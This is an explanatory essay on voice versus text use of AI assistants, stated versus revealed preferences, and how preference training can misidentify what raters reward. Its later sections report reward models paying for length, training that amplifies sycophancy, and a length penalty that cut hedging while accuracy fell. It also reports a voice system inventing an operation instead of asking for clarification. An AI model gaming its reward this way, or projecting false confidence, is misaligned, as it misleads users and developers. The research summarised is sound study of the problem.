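A company may also store what someone tells an AI, which is not a risk when chatting with a stranger on a train. People who chose the AI and people who chose the stranger each thought their own choice was more confidential, but both groups were guessing about what happens to the text. Wuttke and colleagues recommend telling people what an AI interviewer stores and whether humans will read the transcript.

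### How many people talk to their assistants?

Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reports that 63% of the app's users talk to it. *Google Gemini Passes 1B Monthly Users, 63% Now Use Voice* (Southern, 2026) points out that Google did not explain how it measured this share or over what period. Someone who typed two hundred messages in a month and spoke one might count as a voice user.

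The share of ChatGPT users who speak to it looks much lower. More than 150 million people a week were doing so in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*. By November it was 250 million of 1.2 billion weekly users, or about a fifth, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). Google reports monthly users and OpenAI weekly ones, so the two shares don't show that Gemini's users are more likely to speak to it.

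OpenAI's count also includes dictation, in which software turns the user's speech into a written message. Dictation offers the ease of talking without a live exchange, and the user can still fix mistakes before sending. The count treats a person who dictates because she hates typing the same as one who wants a spoken conversation, though they are choosing different things. El-Shinnawy and Markus had the same problem with voice mail, which some callers wanted and others just ended up with.

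OpenAI expects voice to become the main way people use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026). Atty Eleti, who leads work on ChatGPT's voice feature, has talked with it on walks for 30 or 40 minutes at a time and thinks it could become "a kind of primary interface to computing", quoted in eWeek's *GPT-Live Explained*.

A product leader's enthusiasm for a new channel is weak evidence that people will use it, as AT&T's forecast of a million Picturephones showed. But the success of texting is also weak evidence that people won't want to talk to an assistant, because some of them texted to avoid a human listener. Until recently, typing to an assistant also got better answers. Axios reports that OpenAI's executives acknowledged that the older voice feature did not pass questions to the company's best models. A user who typed a hard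 question in 2025 may have wanted a better answer and had no objection to talking.

Users therefore had to choose between better answers and speech, so we could not tell from the old usage figures which mattered. OpenAI changed this in July 2026 with a voice model called GPT-Live, which can hand a hard question to a stronger model. It also addresses the complaint in the German interviews by letting users pause without being cut off. Voice use then rose by about two thirds in four months. We would expect a rise if poor quality had held voice back, but the total number of users was also growing, and OpenAI had meanwhile brought the new voice feature to desktop computers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations*).

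People often use voice for reasons that have little to do with warmth or ambiguity. OpenAI says people use it for hands-free help, language practice and bedtime stories, and Google says busy parents are 43% more likely than others to use it for everyday tasks. A father holding a baby talks to his phone because he can't type. Daft and Lengel didn't count free hands as a source of richness, so people could choose voice for reasons outside their theory, just as they chose texting because of its price.

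The same pattern appears with video. Google says one in five conversations in Gemini Live, the app's spoken mode, also uses the camera or screen sharing, and it mentions students and people doing home repairs. The Picturephone showed the caller's face, whereas someone doing a home repair can show the assistant a leaking pipe, which gives it more information without requiring the user to look presentable.

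An avatar, an animated face for the assistant, would let users see expressions without being seen, so it would offer richness with very little exposure. If people who turn down video calls liked avatars, that would suggest they turn down the calls because they dislike being looked at. They might also like neither. In Kumar and Epley's experiments, adding video to voice did not make strangers feel closer.

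### Preferences that change with use

All these figures describe people who are still getting used to assistants, and their preferences may change. In 1999 the management researchers John Carlson and Robert Zmud proposed channel expansion theory, according to which a medium seems richer to people as they gain experience with the medium, the topic, the other person and the organisation. A new employee may find a colleague's two-line email cold and puzzling, but after three years she can tell from the missing "thanks" that he is in a hurry.

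If the theory is right, a survey of beginners will understate how much people can do with a medium. The theory is limited, though, because Carlson and Zmud worked mainly with email, and because no amount of practice will let a reader hear a voice in a typed message. It also fits an assistant imperfectly, because a developer can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, whereas a colleague remains the same person. Wuttke and colleagues ran into this when OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before their interviews were to start. With the same instructions, the new model lost track of the conversation and asked too many questions, so they went back to the older one.

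After just five minutes of typed conversation with an AI, people in the study by Shi and colleagues rated its emotional support about a point higher on the seven-point scale than they had beforehand, including those who had wanted a human. This resembles channel expansion, although the ratings measured support rather than richness.

How much people enjoyed the conversation depended on whether they had chosen an AI or a human. Among those who had chosen an AI, people who got one were 1.2 points more satisfied than people who got a human. Among those who had chosen a human, the AI was about half a point ahead on satisfaction but not clearly ahead on empathy, enjoyment or the wish to continue. Another AI model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both groups. So people valued the same quality of reply more when they had chosen an AI, and a trial that gives everyone an AI will combine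 two quite different reactions.

Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would choose to talk to an AI or a human, both before a conversation and afterward, when the question was about next time. Among those who talked to an AI, the share choosing an AI barely changed, going from 68% to 70%. Among those who talked to a human stranger, it fell from 62% to 46%. Most of the final difference between the groups came from people becoming more willing to talk to a stranger after having done so.

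The fourth study is better evidence that using an AI changes preferences. It was a randomised trial, run with OpenAI, in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or free conversation, and to text or one of two voice styles. Nobody in this trial chose between an AI and a human partner, so the finding that support is better when chosen comes only from the five-minute conversations.

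| Whom people would choose for personal issues | AI, before | AI, after | Human, before | Human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |
| Personal topics | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Free conversation | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The group with non-personal topics is the most informative. They practiced with ChatGPT for just as many days but became no more willing to discuss personal matters with it. People had to use it for something personal before they wanted to do so again. This fits Carlson and Zmud's theory, which lists experience with a topic separately from experience with a medium.

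The shift was modest. After a month of talking about personal matters with an AI every day, far more people still chose a human than an AI. The answers are also stated preferences, which may not match what people do the next time they are upset. The researchers analysed only the 981 people, of the 2,539 who enrolled, who kept up the conversations and surveys, and people who disliked the experience may have been more likely to stop.

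The shift was larger among people who received more emotional support in their conversations. For instance, people were more likely to choose an AI at the end if ChatGPT had validated their feelings more often. But people who were warming to the AI may have confided more and so received more sympathy. The trial randomised the topic, not the amount of sympathy, so we can't tell from it whether the sympathy or the warming came first.

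Either way, a developer can't assume that users' preferences exist before the product and only need to be measured. If an assistant steers people towards personal conversation, more of its users will later say they want it. Some will have discovered that they like it, but others may be like the student who emails every old friend and never finds out how a call would have gone. Shi and colleagues suggest that an assistant could encourage people in emotional conversations to contact other people as well.

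Preferences for voice may be just as unsettled. Seven in ten people in the trial had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before it began, so if they had said then that they preferred typing, they would have been judging voice mode without having tried it.

### An assistant is more than a channel

A user who switches from typing to speaking may get a different model, as the German respondents did, whereas someone who calls her sister instead of texting reaches the same person. Even a single voice may rely on more than one system. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-Live passes harder tasks to a stronger model while it keeps the conversation going. A user who prefers typing to an assistant may therefore be judging the medium or the competence of the system that responds, and the two are hard to separate.

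An assistant is also a tool, and people judge a tool by whether it works. Lee and colleagues tested their voice system with six requests it could not carry out. It should have asked for clarification each time, but in three cases it made up an operation that ran without an error message. A warmer voice or a face would not have helped the user in those cases, and might have made the result easier to believe. Media richness theory doesn't cover this problem because it deals with media such as the telephone, which carry messages between people but don't answer questions themselves.

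The comparison with texting is weakest when the assistant works as an agent, carrying out a task over minutes or hours while the user does something else. A conversation takes up both parties' time, but someone who asks an agent to compare forty insurance policies may want to spend thirty seconds on the request and come back after lunch. She wants more asynchrony than texting provides, with no conversation until the work is done.

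People can use voice for work that an AI does unattended. Eleti expects people to use voice to manage "increasingly complex long-running agentic work", and Forlini describes users who speak a task to a desktop computer and leave their hands free. A person might give the instructions aloud on a walk, where talking is easy, and read the results at a desk, where skimming is quicker than listening. Asking whether she prefers voice or text would then miss that she wants voice for the instructions and text for the results.

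Counts of voice users don't measure how often people leave agents to work unattended, and measures of time spent could mislead. Someone who chats with an assistant for forty minutes looks like a keener user than someone who gives it a three-hour job and closes the laptop, even if the second person relies on it for far more.

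## Should an AI learn from what people say or from what they choose?

Someone who gives an agent a three-hour job isn't there to correct it, so the agent needs to know beforehand what she wants. She can tell it, or it can infer her preferences from her past choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent might buy a non-refundable ticket with a very long layover, which the traveller wanted to avoid but didn't think to rule out. The agent might have learned about this preference from past bookings, but it could also have drawn the wrong conclusions from them if the earlier trips were for work and an employer was paying.

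### Choosing between lotteries

Ellis and Huang compared the two kinds of evidence in an online experiment with 267 American adults. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, for example between a guaranteed prize and a good chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar problems. They could look back at their choices as they wrote, and they had a reason to write carefully because their bonus could depend on what the AI chose. Afterwards they made choices in 13 new problems, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to test the AI.

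The researchers gave the 13 earlier choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, and the instructions to another. They also tried giving Claude less information, or instructions that Claude itself had written after looking at the person's choices.

| What the AI knew about the person | Later choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
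| Instructions Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

An AI that learned from a person's choices did nine percentage points better than one that knew nothing about the person, while an AI that learned from the person's instructions did six points better. This three-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13.

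Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they were hard or designed to expose unusual attitudes to risk. Two easy choices were not enough. In some of the easy problems one lottery was plainly better, and we learn little about a person from a choice that nearly everyone makes.

Claude's instructions did about as well as the choices, so words can convey most of what the choices contained, but people's own instructions left much of it out. Theirs averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. People wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote more about "expected value". But when Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than people's own.

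Choices had the largest advantage over instructions for people whose preferences are hard to sum up in a rule. To use made-up prizes, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second problem divides both chances by four, so expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk, implies that the preference should stay the same, but many people reverse it. For people who made no such reversals in the experiment, choices and instructions worked about equally well. For those who made four, the most the test could detect, the advantage of choices was about six points larger. These people would have to describe how they feel about certainty as well as money, while their choices already reflect both.

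Choices were the better guide for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the remaining 27%. The researchers also asked people which of the two they wanted to give the AI. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that worked better for them, which is not clearly better than chance. This may be weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it seems, because with 13 questions the better source was often ahead by only one or two, partly by luck.

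### Later choices as the yardstick

Ellis and Huang count a prediction as right if it matches what the person later chose, which favours learning from choices. Suppose a man writes "don't gamble with my money" but takes the long shot whenever he is offered one. An AI that copies his habit will score far better than one that follows his instruction, even though he may have written the instruction because he wants help with the habit. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when impatience or a wish to look good makes their statements differ from their choices. This is probably a minor problem with small lotteries, but it would be a bigger one with food, spending or evening plans.

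The new problems were also similar to the old ones. Two were old problems with the stakes multiplied by ten, and most of the rest were slight variations. Old choices are most useful when the new problems are this similar, just as choices between letters, calls and meetings could predict more choices of the same kind. The experiment doesn't show how well 13 lottery choices would help an AI choose the person's health insurance. A statement such as "I couldn't pay a bill of more than $500" might help more with that.

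When a user's instructions and choices conflict, an AI agent must decide which to follow, and current models differ. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Two assistants may therefore treat the same user differently without the user knowing why.

### Abstract priorities

Lotteries have few attributes, and the experiment displayed all of them on the screen. An assistant's answers differ in many more ways, some of which people rarely think about. The largest public source of evidence on this is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which reports data collected from 1,500 people in late 2023. Participants first used sliders to rate how important it was to them that an AI be factual, safe, creative and so on. Then they held conversations in which up to four models answered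 the same opening message, and rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Finally, they rated how well the best answer did on the same attributes and how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it.

Kirk and colleagues call the ratings "contextual preferences" rather than "revealed preferences", because economists attach particular assumptions to the second term. Unlike the survey answers, the ratings are about something the person has just read. The priorities people stated in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for their choices.

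In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the dataset to ask whether the weak link means that people don't know what they want. They analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 models, and compared only answers to the same message. If a woman says that safety matters especially to her, an answer's safety should raise her rating of it more than it raises other people's. Checking this requires a measure of how safe each answer is.

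Chen and colleagues began with features a computer can count: cautionary phrases as a measure of safety, numbers and capitalised words for factual content, and variety of vocabulary for creativity. By these measures, a typical increase in how much someone prioritised an attribute raised that attribute's effect on their ratings by only 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero.

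The researchers then measured the same attributes by what other participants thought of the model that wrote the answer. By this measure, priorities did matter. In an analysis that combined the measures, the effect was 0.85 points for other people's perceptions and zero for the text features.

The likely reason is that readers don't judge answers by the features the text measures count. The density of numbers in an answer was almost unrelated to how factual it seemed, and cautionary phrases didn't make answers seem safer. Longer answers did seem more factual. Someone who says he wants factual answers and rewards answers that seem factual is being consistent, even if a measure such as a count of capital letters suggests otherwise.

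People mostly thought the same models were factual, helpful and creative, so the result might have reflected a general liking for good models. When Chen and colleagues removed this general impression of quality, the effect fell to 0.29 points but remained clear. The effect disappeared when they matched each priority with perceptions of the wrong attribute. It is harder to rule out that the perceptions worked better partly because averaging many people's views reduced the noise. People may also perceive a model as factual when it is often wrong, so an AI could satisfy a stated wish for facts in appearance only.

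### Concrete requests

The survey had no question about length, the feature most strongly associated with ratings. A typical step up in length was associated with ratings 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.9 points higher, and refusals and disclaimers with ratings 2.1 points lower. People's relative priorities among the seven attributes did not detectably predict how much they rewarded length.

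Participants' written comments did predict how much they rewarded length. After each conversation, participants could say what would have made it better. Those who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations rewarded length less, and those who had asked for longer ones rewarded it more. A typical difference in these requests shifted the effect of length by about 0.8 points. The pattern held when Chen and colleagues used only requests made before the conversation in question, so participants weren't just explaining ratings they had already given.

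"Keep it shorter" is easier to act on than "be helpful" because it names a concrete attribute and a direction. Two people who both put helpfulness first may mean different things, one wanting two lines and the other a full page. Whether stated preferences can be trusted therefore depends a good deal on what people were asked.

The evidence for this covers only one attribute well. The link between comments on formatting and the reward for lists was too uncertain to count as evidence. The software that searched the comments also missed around four fifths of the requests about length. And the PRISM researchers had told the models to keep answers under 50 words, so even the "long" answers were short by the standards of most assistants. A preference for 80 words over 40 might not extend to answers of several hundred words.

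### How much does it help to know the person?

Chen and colleagues next tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher in conversations they had set aside for the test. A basic model of what everyone tended to like, with no information about the individual, was right for 65.8% of pairs. They then added different kinds of information to see whether the predictions would improve.

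| What the researchers changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A better model of everybody's ratings | +1.11 |
| The person's comments and requests in other conversations | +0.13 |
| Which models the person had liked before | +0.13 |
| The person's own description of the AI they wanted | +0.06 |
| Weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| The person's stated priorities, used in four ways | −0.23 to +0.02 |
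| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |

The most useful kind of personal information corrected about one prediction in 770. Of the three small gains, only the one from comments and requests was clearly above zero, and even that might not hold after adjusting for how many things the researchers tried. Although the predictions were again judged against what people did, learning from a person's earlier ratings did not reliably beat asking them.

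Some people consistently reward length more than others do, but the typical participant had only six conversations, and estimates from one half of someone's conversations were almost unrelated to estimates from the other half. Six conversations revealed little, while two lottery choices were as informative as a written instruction. Ellis and Huang chose their lottery problems so that people with different attitudes to risk would answer differently. PRISM participants talked about whatever they liked, and the answers they compared differed in length, tone, accuracy and much else, so each rating revealed less about how they valued any one attribute.

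Knowing a person's tastes exactly could help much more, according to Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They used votes on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, to estimate how widely tastes vary. They then calculated that people would prefer an answer picked to suit the message over one from the model with the widest appeal 54% of the time, and an answer picked to suit both the message and the person 65% of the time.

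The 65% is for simulated users whose tastes the system knows perfectly, and the system chooses among ten finished answers. When it had to pick a model in advance, using 40 of a person's past choices, the figure was 53%. Fradkin and colleagues estimate how much there is to gain from knowing someone's tastes, and Chen and colleagues found that a short history delivers little of that gain. Fradkin and colleagues also found that describing a user's tastes to a model in words worked about as well as picking the answer. The researchers based those descriptions on their estimates of the users' tastes, so the result agrees with the lottery experiment that the hard part is finding out a preference, and that a written description can convey it once it is known.

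### The same people two years later

None of this shows how people react to a model adapted to them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X* by bringing back 530 of the PRISM participants about two years later. Participants first saw the descriptions of a good AI they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that their description still reflected what they wanted, although the share who used AI daily had grown from 5% to 32%. This may overstate how settled their preferences were, because agreeing with one's own old words takes little effort. But fewer than half edited the text when given the chance, and most edits were small.

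People then talked with four unlabelled models. One was an ordinary small model. The researchers had trained another on everyone's PRISM ratings, and a third on those ratings with extra weight for the individual's own tastes. They gave the fourth a written profile of the person. After the first answer, people chose the personally trained model 31.8% of the time, the one trained on everyone's ratings 28.5%, the ordinary model 22.0% and the one with the profile 17.7%.

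Training on everyone's ratings raised a model's average score by 4.3 points out of 100, and adding the individual's ratings raised it by only another 1.5. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that knowing what people like in general helps more than knowing what a particular person likes.

People liked the model given a written profile of them less than one given no information about them, but this is weak evidence against using stated preferences. Some profiles contained only demographic facts, such as age and employment. Others were summaries that an AI had written from demographics, stated wishes and past ratings together. The model with the profile also wrote the shortest answers, averaging 262 characters against 306 for the ordinary model and 355 for the two trained ones. Once Kirk and colleagues allowed for length, most of its disadvantage disappeared, so people may have been rejecting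 the short answers rather than the use of a profile.

*PRISM-X* also shows that inferences about preferences depend on which behaviour an observer treats as a choice. People's ratings of the models and the amounts they said they would pay for each indicated the same favourite 72% of the time. Signals a company could collect without asking, such as which model a person wrote to first and how much they typed, matched the explicit answers only 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four models.

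### Readers and their tastes

Taste in fiction should suit learning from choices, because many readers can tell which passage they prefer without being able to say why. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had 60 people fill in a survey about their reading and then choose between 100 pairs of short passages. Readers agreed with each other only slightly. A model trained on 90 of one person's choices predicted the rest with 75.8% accuracy, and with 15 choices it reached about 70%. Methods using only the survey answers reached 60–63%, and adding the survey to the choices didn't help.

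The 75.8% score is inflated because Chung and colleagues tested the model on ten pairs at a time, after each of ten rounds of training, and kept the best score. Random guessing in every round would average about 74% by that method. The inflation is smaller for a real model, because successive rounds of training resemble one another, but we can't tell how much smaller from the published figure.

Two other results in the same study avoid the problem. A simple statistical model trained on one reader's choices reached about 62%. An AI model reached 61% when it read a profile based on 90 choices, and 61% again when it read only the reader's survey answers. By these figures, what readers said was about as useful as what they chose. Chung and colleagues also point out that their survey may have asked the wrong questions. It covered favourite genres and whether a reader values "skillful and rich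 language", which are closer to the abstract priorities in PRISM than to a request for less dialogue.

People can also be mistaken about what influences them. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people to choose which of two imaginary emails they would rather have an AI draft. In a survey afterwards, people ranked urgency as the most important factor, but the effort of writing the email predicted their choices and urgency did not. A rule that weighted four factors by how important people said they were predicted 57.7% of choices, slightly worse than a rule that weighted all four equally (58.9%). A rule based on behaviour predicted 61.3%.

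Lai and colleagues overstate this when they call it a complete inversion of preferences, because people ranked effort almost level with urgency. Their more useful finding is that 20% of the explanations people gave while making each choice mentioned urgency, but 66% of people mentioned it when they looked back at the end. A reason someone gives on the spot may therefore be less distorted than a general account afterwards.

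### What each kind of evidence hides

The media studies had problems with both statements and choices. A woman who says she prefers "personal" contact may mean hearing a friend's voice or hearing from the friend every day, and those point to different media. Her statement shows that something matters a lot to her, but not which measurable attribute it is. Sending a text is a concrete choice, but it doesn't show why she made it.

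A concrete request reduces both problems. Aerospace staff told El-Shinnawy and Markus that email was easy to edit and file, two attributes missing from the richness scale. People who asked for shorter answers likewise named an attribute missing from the PRISM survey. In both cases, people's descriptions of their own experience in their own words were more helpful than statements from a list that researchers had drawn up beforehand.

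Even so, some preferences may be hard to put into words. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts, including votes on stories and decisions to accept scientific papers. They compared models trained directly on the judgements with models that could use only written criteria and simple checks. They estimate that at least 85% of preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law can be put into words, but as little as 61% in fields such as creative writing and peer review.

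These are the shared tastes of groups, and software searched for the criteria far more thoroughly than a person filling in a settings page would, so most individuals will describe their own tastes less accurately. Still, the figures suggest that for a lot of practical work the main obstacle is finding the right words, and an AI could help people do that.

### When is each the better guide?

Past choices are most useful when the decision is familiar, the options resemble those the person chose between before, and the person has seen how those choices turned out. An agent that reorders someone's groceries can learn more from a year of receipts than from a paragraph the person writes about healthy eating, at least if the goal is to buy what they will eat. Choices are also a good guide to tastes that are hard to describe, such as the tone of a letter. But the options have to differ in ways that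 show which attribute the person prefers. To isolate length, for example, a developer can show two versions of an answer that say the same thing at different lengths.

What people say is the better guide when their circumstances have changed or the options are new. An agent planning a couple's first trip with a baby can learn little from their past holidays but a lot from the request "no changes of plane". Statements are also the only way to learn about limits that have never come up. A man who has never been asked to share his medical records can still say that he would refuse.

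A request about the current task should usually count for more than past choices or general priorities. Fradkin and colleagues describe a user who normally likes detailed explanations but asks for a short one today. Giving a detailed explanation based on the user's history would be a mistake, even though the history is accurate.

The hardest cases are those in which people's choices conflict with their goals. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone learning a new subject who keeps asking for direct answers. An assistant that learned from these requests would supply the answers, while one that aimed to help her learn would offer hints. If she has said that she wants to understand the subject, the assistant has reason to give that goal some weight, since people sometimes choose what they later regret. But she may have a deadline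 tonight and want the answer. The assistant can ask whether she wants the answer or hints, and her reply will be better evidence than anything it could infer from her requests.

People are poor at judging what has influenced them, so asking them about it is less useful. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people customer reviews of products along with AI-written summaries. People said the reviews had helped them more than the summaries, but the summaries sometimes changed their opinions more. The summaries had much more influence when people saw them first. Anyone who looked only at the final opinions would have mistaken some of the effect of the page layout for a preference about the product.

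People also care how an AI learns about them. In the survey at the end of *PRISM-X*, participants gave methods that rely on their explicit statements and ratings an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100. Methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits averaged 52. The differences in accuracy are often just a few points, so this preference is a good reason to ask people directly.

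An agent could combine the two by writing down the preferences a person's choices seem to express, as Claude did in the lottery experiment. The person could then strike out whatever was due to habit, price or an employer's travel policy. Ellis and Huang tested the descriptions but did not let people correct them, so we don't know whether corrections would make them more accurate or only more flattering.

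## How can preference-learning methods make the same mistake?

An assistant has a default way of answering before it has any information about a particular user, and developers shape much of that default by training on other people's judgements. A media researcher who misunderstood why people phoned each other would have made a bad forecast about texting. The effects are wider when developers misunderstand why people prefer one answer to another, because they build the misunderstanding into a product that hundreds of millions of people may use.

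### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually fit a reward model to raters' picks with the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. For two answers to the same request, A and B, it is:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

This is the logistic formula from the example about letters, calls and texts, with scores in place of values. In that example we calculated the choices from known values, but a developer starts with the choices and looks for the scores that make them most likely. If 60% of raters pick A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 40, or about 0.41. Only the gap matters, since adding ten points to both scores would not change the prediction.

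The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the way it answered before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out what this step would produce if it worked perfectly. The new chance of each answer is proportional to:

old chance × e^(pressure × score)

Suppose an assistant starts by giving long answers 20% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer a long answer to a short one. Each unit of pressure, meaning how hard the developer pushes for high scores, multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1.5.

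| Pressure | Share of answers that are long |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

Four in ten raters preferred the short answer, but an assistant trained under strong optimization pressure hardly ever gives one. Training can turn a mild majority preference into a nearly fixed habit. This is fine if the reward model's scores reflect the right attribute, but otherwise it makes a small error in those scores much more serious.

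### Paying for length

A thorough answer is usually longer than a careless one, so raters who want thoroughness will mostly pick longer answers. A reward model that credits length may then fit their picks about as well as one that credits thoroughness, just as richness alone could explain the old choices between letters, calls and meetings. The two reward models would score a padded answer differently, because it is long without being thorough. If padded answers are rare in the comparisons, the developer has little evidence about which model is right.

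Media researchers could keep using a mistaken model until somebody invented a medium that exposed it. Training exposes the mistake much sooner because it pushes the assistant towards whatever scores well, so the assistant will start padding its answers if padded answers score higher.

Researchers call this problem reward misidentification. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites work going back to 2021 showing that many reward functions can fit the same comparisons, and that collecting more comparisons does not settle which is correct. Answer length was one of the first examples researchers studied closely in chatbots. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes some early remedies. Singhal and colleagues suggested balancing the lengths of the answers in the training data, or subtracting points for length. ODIN, a 2024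 method, splits the score into one part for quality and another for length, and discards the length part before training the assistant.

By 2026 some developers had overcorrected for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can be lengthened without changing whether it is correct. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

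None of the five models reliably scored correct answers above wrong ones regardless of length. The oldest favoured padded answers and did no better than chance when the correct answer was of normal length. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to remove the bias towards length, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A long-winded correct proof is annoying, but most people with homework to hand in would prefer it to a short wrong one.

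Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from inside the reward models. They compared a model's internal activity on padded and unpadded correct answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and subtracted it before the model produced a score. This reduced the bias in the old model and the newer ones. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

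Correcting for length can still cause other problems, because length is also correlated with other attributes. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for every extra word. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model's expressed confidence rose from 80% to 84% while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

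They suggest that a length penalty discourages phrases such as "I'm not certain, but", which add words and which reward models already tend to mark down. The developer sees shorter answers and may conclude that the fix has worked. The result comes from one small model with a fairly stiff penalty, so the size of the loss may differ in larger systems. It does show that when one bundled attribute is removed from a score, the assistant can still exploit another.

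Their survey of 30 published remedies suggests that developers could easily miss this. None of the 30 had enough published evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it. With five of them, answers got worse in at least one setting. One of these was the method by Fein and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the survey. That method did improve answers with four of the five reward models.

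Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful fix from one that moved the bias to another attribute, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. This is because the retrained assistant will write answers unlike those in the test. Testers have to examine what the assistant writes after training, and measure confidence and flattery as well as length. Even then, they cover only the attributes they thought to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type to the attributes that can raise an answer's score, and the full list is unknown.

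### The same words, read and heard

The conditions under which raters judge answers can affect which ones they prefer. Most preference data come from people reading on a screen. Developers of voice assistants often convert these written answers into speech and assume that listeners will prefer the same ones.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) tested that assumption with 94 people in the United States. It used 100 exchanges from PRISM, the public collection of rated conversations. Each exchange had two answers to the same message. About half of the participants read the answers, and the rest heard them in a synthetic voice. Each answer received about nine ratings in each form, on a scale from 1 to 100. Readers and listeners gave the higher average rating to the same answer in 53 of the 100 exchanges, about as many as would be expected by chance.

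Raters often disagree even when they all read or all listen. On a subset of 30 exchanges, the researchers split each group of raters at random and compared the two halves. Readers agreed with other readers on the winner only 54% of the time, and listeners agreed with other listeners 56% of the time. The 53% agreement between readers and listeners is therefore no evidence that people want different things from speech and text.

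The comparison isn't quite fair, because each half had only four or five raters per answer, and averages from so few people are noisier than averages from nine. Two full groups of readers would probably agree more often than two half groups. Near-ties also account for some of the disagreement, because a couple of unusual raters can decide the winner when two answers are about equally good. Readers and listeners agreed more often when Broukhim and colleagues counted only exchanges in which both groups had a clear favourite.

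A statistical model of the individual ratings gives better evidence. Listening did not shift preferences in any one direction overall, but the model fitted the ratings clearly better when it let the effect of listening vary between exchanges. The typical shift was about 13 points, towards one answer in some exchanges and towards the other in others. So the form of the answer seems to matter, though the figure of 53 doesn't show how much.

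In one exchange, a user asked for an interesting fact about fish, and one answer gave three facts while the other gave one. Readers preferred the three facts, by 82 points to 48. Listeners preferred the single fact, by 91 to 58, and one complained that the longer answer had gone off course. This may be because a reader can skim the extra facts, while a listener has to sit through them. The researchers picked this exchange because the disagreement was so large, so it isn't typical. But listeners also rewarded length less in general. A typical increase in length raised an answer's score by about 3.5 points among listeners, compared with 4.9 among readers.

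When listeners preferred one answer, they had also rated the two closer together than readers did, about 28 points apart on average compared with 42. A developer who treated every gap below 30 points as a tie, because that worked for text, would discard many real preferences about speech. Part of the difference between listeners and readers may come from the rather flat voice used in the main study, since a more expressive voice brought listeners' results closer to those of readers.

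A developer who trains a voice assistant on ratings from people who read its answers takes much the same risk as media researchers who asked managers to fill in questionnaires about conversations they weren't having. Having people listen to the answers before rating them is a fairly simple remedy, but it is slow. Listeners took 136 seconds over each pair of answers, compared with 79 seconds for readers.

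### When a majority outvotes a larger loss

Lonely people and anxious people wanted different things from a phone, so the average of their preferences described neither group. Preference learning can make a worse mistake by favouring a style that does more harm than good.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether an assistant should behave as if it were on a call, with quick spoken exchanges and little time to think. For 60% of users this is an improvement worth 1 point. The other 40% find it stressful and lose 3 points. The average effect is:

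0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

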